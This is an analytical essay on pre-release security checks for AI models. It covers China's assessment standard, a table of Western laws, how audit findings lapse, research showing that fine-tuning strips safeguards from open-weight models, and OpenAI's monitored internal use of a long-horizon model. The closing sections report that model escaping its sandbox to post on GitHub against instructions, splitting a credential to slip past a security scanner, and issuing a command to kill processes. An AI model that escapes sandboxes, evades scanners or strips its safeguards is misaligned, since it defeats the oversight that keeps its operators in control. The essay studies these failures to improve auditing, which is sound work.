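China comes closest to requiring permission. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. This is formally a filing, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must accept it before a public launch. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also asked the models questions, many on political subjects.

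TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, set minimum sample sizes and pass marks for the provider's assessment. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, builds on it.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
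| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The requirement in the final row is a good idea that Western rules lack, because it stops a model from passing by refusing everything. But "security" in this standard mostly concerns the content of a model's answers. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A model could pass by avoiding forbidden political opinions and still help a skilled hacker break into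 a bank.

The samples are large enough to estimate how a model behaves on similar questions. If 100 of 1,000 random answers are unacceptable, the model barely passes, and its true rate of unacceptable answers is probably between 8% and 12%. A model can therefore pass and still give unacceptable answers often, even when nobody is trying to jailbreak it.

Repeating a test can also let a model pass when it should fail. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions falls short of the 95% standard, but would pass a test of 300 randomly chosen questions about one time in ten. If the provider ran the test five times, each with a new random sample, the model would have about a 41% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). A regulator should therefore ask how many times the provider ran the test.

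The check on training data is weak against deliberate tampering. In the poisoning experiment, a random sample of 4,000 documents from the largest training set would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of the 250 harmful documents.

If the developer of version 4 lied about its score on these standard questions, officials could catch the lie before launch by repeating the test. They would probably miss a lie about 40 hours of expert attacks, which the standard does not measure. The Interim Measures also exclude models that a company does not offer to the public, so a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in would not need a filing.

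### Why the lie could survive until launch

Chinese officials review a service before its public release, but they mostly check things other than the model's security. The European Commission and the Illinois auditor could check security, but neither has to do so before release. The California and New York laws depend mainly on an employee being willing to report problems. The voluntary federal review in Washington might find the weakness in version 4, but it has no penalty for the lie.

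American states could close much of this gap without a licensing system. They could require a developer to give its unredacted test records to an auditor 30 days before launch, and have the auditor check that the public summary matches them. This would expose misreported results, but not weaknesses the red team missed. To limit the delay, the auditor could work while the developer finished testing.

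| Rule and status | Who is covered | What is due before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: law, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework; risk summary by launch | No required check before release; Attorney General enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: law, from January 2027 | Same thresholds | Registration; published framework; risk summary by launch | State office reviews frameworks; Attorney General has an AI enforcement unit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
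| EU AI Act, Article 55: law, enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notification, testing and risk reduction; Model Report for signatories of the code | Developer; external evaluators under the code, with exceptions; Commission if it chooses | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 15: law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems | Conformity assessment | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher for large companies |
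| Illinois SB 315: law, mostly from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same thresholds as California | Disclosure statement; risk summary by launch; framework from 2028 | Independent auditor once a year, not necessarily before release | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| China's Interim Measures: regulation, in force since August 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and accepted filing | Provider, then the internet regulator | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
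| Australia's guardrails: proposal of 2024, not adopted in the 2025 plan | High-risk uses and advanced general-purpose models | Testing and conformity assessment | Developer, an outside body or a regulator | None in force |

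## How long a check stays valid

A developer's honest claim about a model's security can become false, because the model, its filters and attackers' methods all change after the test. Suppose an auditor confirms in January the earlier claim that version 4, with all filters on, withstands 40 hours of expert effort. The auditor tested one set of weights with particular filters and tools, using the attacks known at the time. If any of these changes, the finding may no longer hold.

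### One finding over a year

In this invented year, the developer does nothing unusual.

| Month | What happens | Does the January finding still apply? | What is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The developer loosens a filter that blocks too many harmless requests | No, because the testers attacked the stricter filter | New attacks on the whole system before the change goes live |
| April | It fine-tunes the model to do bookkeeping | No, because the weights are different | New tests of refusals and dangerous skills |
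| June | It gives the model a web browser and lets it run code | No, because the model can now look things up and act | New tests of misuse and of conduct within limits |
| August | It extends the longest task from one hour to three days | Only for short tasks | Tests as long as the new tasks |
| September | A researcher publishes a new kind of jailbreak | Nobody knows until someone tries it | A test with the new attack within days |
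| October | The developer moves the same files and settings to another data centre | Yes | A check of the hashes and settings, and a separate check of how the new site protects the weights |
| December | A criminal uses the model in a real break-in | It is in doubt | An investigation, then a repeat of whichever test should have caught the problem |

If the auditor returned only the next January, the loosened filter would have been in use for 11 months.

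Fine-tuning a model for bookkeeping could weaken its safeguards, even if the training data contains nothing about hacking. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless material had this effect. The paper also says that testers often evaluate only the original model.

The browser matters even if the model lacked a dangerous skill in January. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove potentially dangerous biology. The models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

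Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If a model takes a forbidden action in 0.1% of hours, it will do so at least once in about 7% of 72-hour tasks (1 − 0.999⁷²). The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI has found that its models retain instructions less well on long tasks.

The September jailbreak is the easiest change to miss because the developer's own records show no change. Someone has to follow the research and try each new attack on the product.

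### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when any of them no longer holds. For version 4, the auditor might write, "Valid until 15 July for the weights with this signed hash, with filter settings 12, no browser, and tasks of up to one hour." The signature identifies the weights exactly, but the developer has to record the filters and permissions separately.

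Repeating the whole audit after every change would cost too much. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit, a developer that changed its filters 40 times a year would pay $12 million to $24 million to audit every change. They propose setting the frequency of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would cover settings and other things that can change daily.

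Automated monitoring is good at catching settings that differ from the audited ones. It might have revealed within hours that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors. But comparing settings can't show that an attacker has found a way past filters that are working as intended.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may stop holding. For models covered by the EU AI Act, it promises to reassess the risks and update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think those reasons no longer hold. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

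Every six months, OpenAI decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice. The first exception could let OpenAI skip an update after the September jailbreak, which changes what attackers can do without changing the model's capabilities. The second is risky if customers keep using the old model after its successor arrives.

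An incident should reopen the decision to release the model. Companies that sign the EU code must report serious incidents to regulators quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The audit contract should require the developer to tell the auditor just as fast. The auditor could then suspend the finding until someone knows which safeguard failed.

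### How big a change needs a new check

The American AI Security Act would require a new review after any "substantial modification", but people disagree about what is substantial. Accountants have established thresholds for deciding whether an error is large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors have not agreed on such thresholds, and that a model's behaviour may change subtly or gradually.

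After each change to a model, the developer could rerun a fixed set of attacks and order a full check if the success rate rose by more than an agreed margin. This is better than a rule based on the amount of further training. Such a rule would be easy to apply, but a small amount of training can undo safeguards, and giving the model a browser requires no training.

Each updated version has to be compared with the audited version. Suppose the margin is a 20% rise in the attackers' success rate, and each of ten updates raises that rate by 10%. Every update would be within the margin when compared with the version before it, but attacks on the tenth would succeed about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as often as attacks on the audited version.

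A fixed set of attacks will also miss some problems, so certain changes should require a retest regardless of how the model scores on those attacks. These changes include new weights, new tools or permissions, looser safeguards and much longer tasks. The retest can be limited to the claims that the change affects. For example, training a model on bookkeeping is a reason to repeat the jailbreak tests, but not to inspect the data centre again.

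A rule that is too strict would also do harm, because a developer that had to wait weeks for approval would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. It makes sense to let a developer tighten a filter in an emergency and have the auditor test it afterwards.

### When anyone can change the model

With open weights, users control almost all these conditions, including the filters and tools, and the developer can't make them install a repaired version.

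Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights. Every model, including five that researchers had trained to resist such attacks, lost its safeguards to at least one kind of tampering while keeping most of its general ability. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests.

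Those safeguards mostly taught the models to refuse, and it is easier to undo a refusal than to teach a model something it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data. These models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

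*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this safeguard in ten thousand steps would cost less than $100 in computing. The attacker would also need a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

The experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish the weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with little effect on their predictions for other proteins. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. The cost of this training rose with the size of the model, but was only about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion weights.

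Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also repeatedly trained the model to do badly on the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's ability to predict medical text. That was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. On medical test questions, the advantage over a more precise kind of filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks.

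These methods raise the cost of restoring dangerous knowledge, but in experiments so far, an individual could still afford it. Getting the right data may be the bigger obstacle, especially if governments keep it secret.

A check before an open release has to cover the modified versions that other people could make. Testers should remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on the dangerous subject, give it search tools and documents, and measure what it can do. They should also combine these steps, because none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given a passage containing the answer. Testers should report how much money and data an attacker would need, as well as how many training steps.

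The altered model should then be compared with models that people can already download, since it adds little danger if it is no more capable than they are. If it would add serious danger, a good refusal score is no reason to publish the weights. The decision to publish also needs a wide safety margin, because the developer can't reverse it if someone later invents a better attack.

There is still a strong case for open release. O'Brien and colleagues cite transparency, research and less concentrated power among its benefits. Anyone can examine the weights, which auditors of closed models often struggle to do. Some findings also last longer, because a researcher can confirm the hash of an old file and scan it for backdoors with tools developed after its release. Open models can also help defenders, as they did in Hugging Face's investigation.

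Keeping the most capable models closed may only delay access to similar capabilities, since Hossain and colleagues estimate that open models are just several months behind. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. The benefits of openness should usually outweigh the risks when altered versions of a model could do little harm, but the case for waiting is much stronger when a model could break into well-protected systems by itself.

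### Before anyone outside has access

A closed model can also cause harm before launch, while only the developer's staff are using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. When OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

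In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service, but the contest rules asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up in this situation, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it.

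In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the scanner did not detect it. A monitor that judged each action separately could have approved every step.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity, but an outside reviewer might have rated one of the misses as more severe. The model had issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

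OpenAI then restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That result covers the redeployed model under its new monitoring, but not the company's hacking tests, in which agents had broken into Hugging Face the week before.

Checks on how developers use their own models internally are still patchy. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that evade oversight. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include internal use.

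Requiring a model to pass a check before internal use would have only partly helped in this case, because OpenAI's tests had missed the failures. Staff found them by using the model under supervision. A developer should therefore widen access in stages, starting with a few monitored users, and turn the failures at each stage into tests for the next.

Even the first stage may come too late, because models use tools and run code during training. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally was becoming riskier, and said it was strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Pausing workloads for assessment delays research, including safety research, so OpenAI gave safety and alignment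 work priority in the move to more secure systems.

Testing a model's behaviour is a poor way to decide whether training may start, because training changes the weights. A check of the training environment stays valid longer. Before a run, someone can verify that the machines have no route to the internet, that the model cannot alter the logs and that staff can stop the run. The safety cases OpenAI has proposed for training could record this evidence. Testers can then test saved copies of the model as training continues. The model should have to pass those tests before it gets access to anything new, such as the company's code or the internet, even if no customer will ever use the model.
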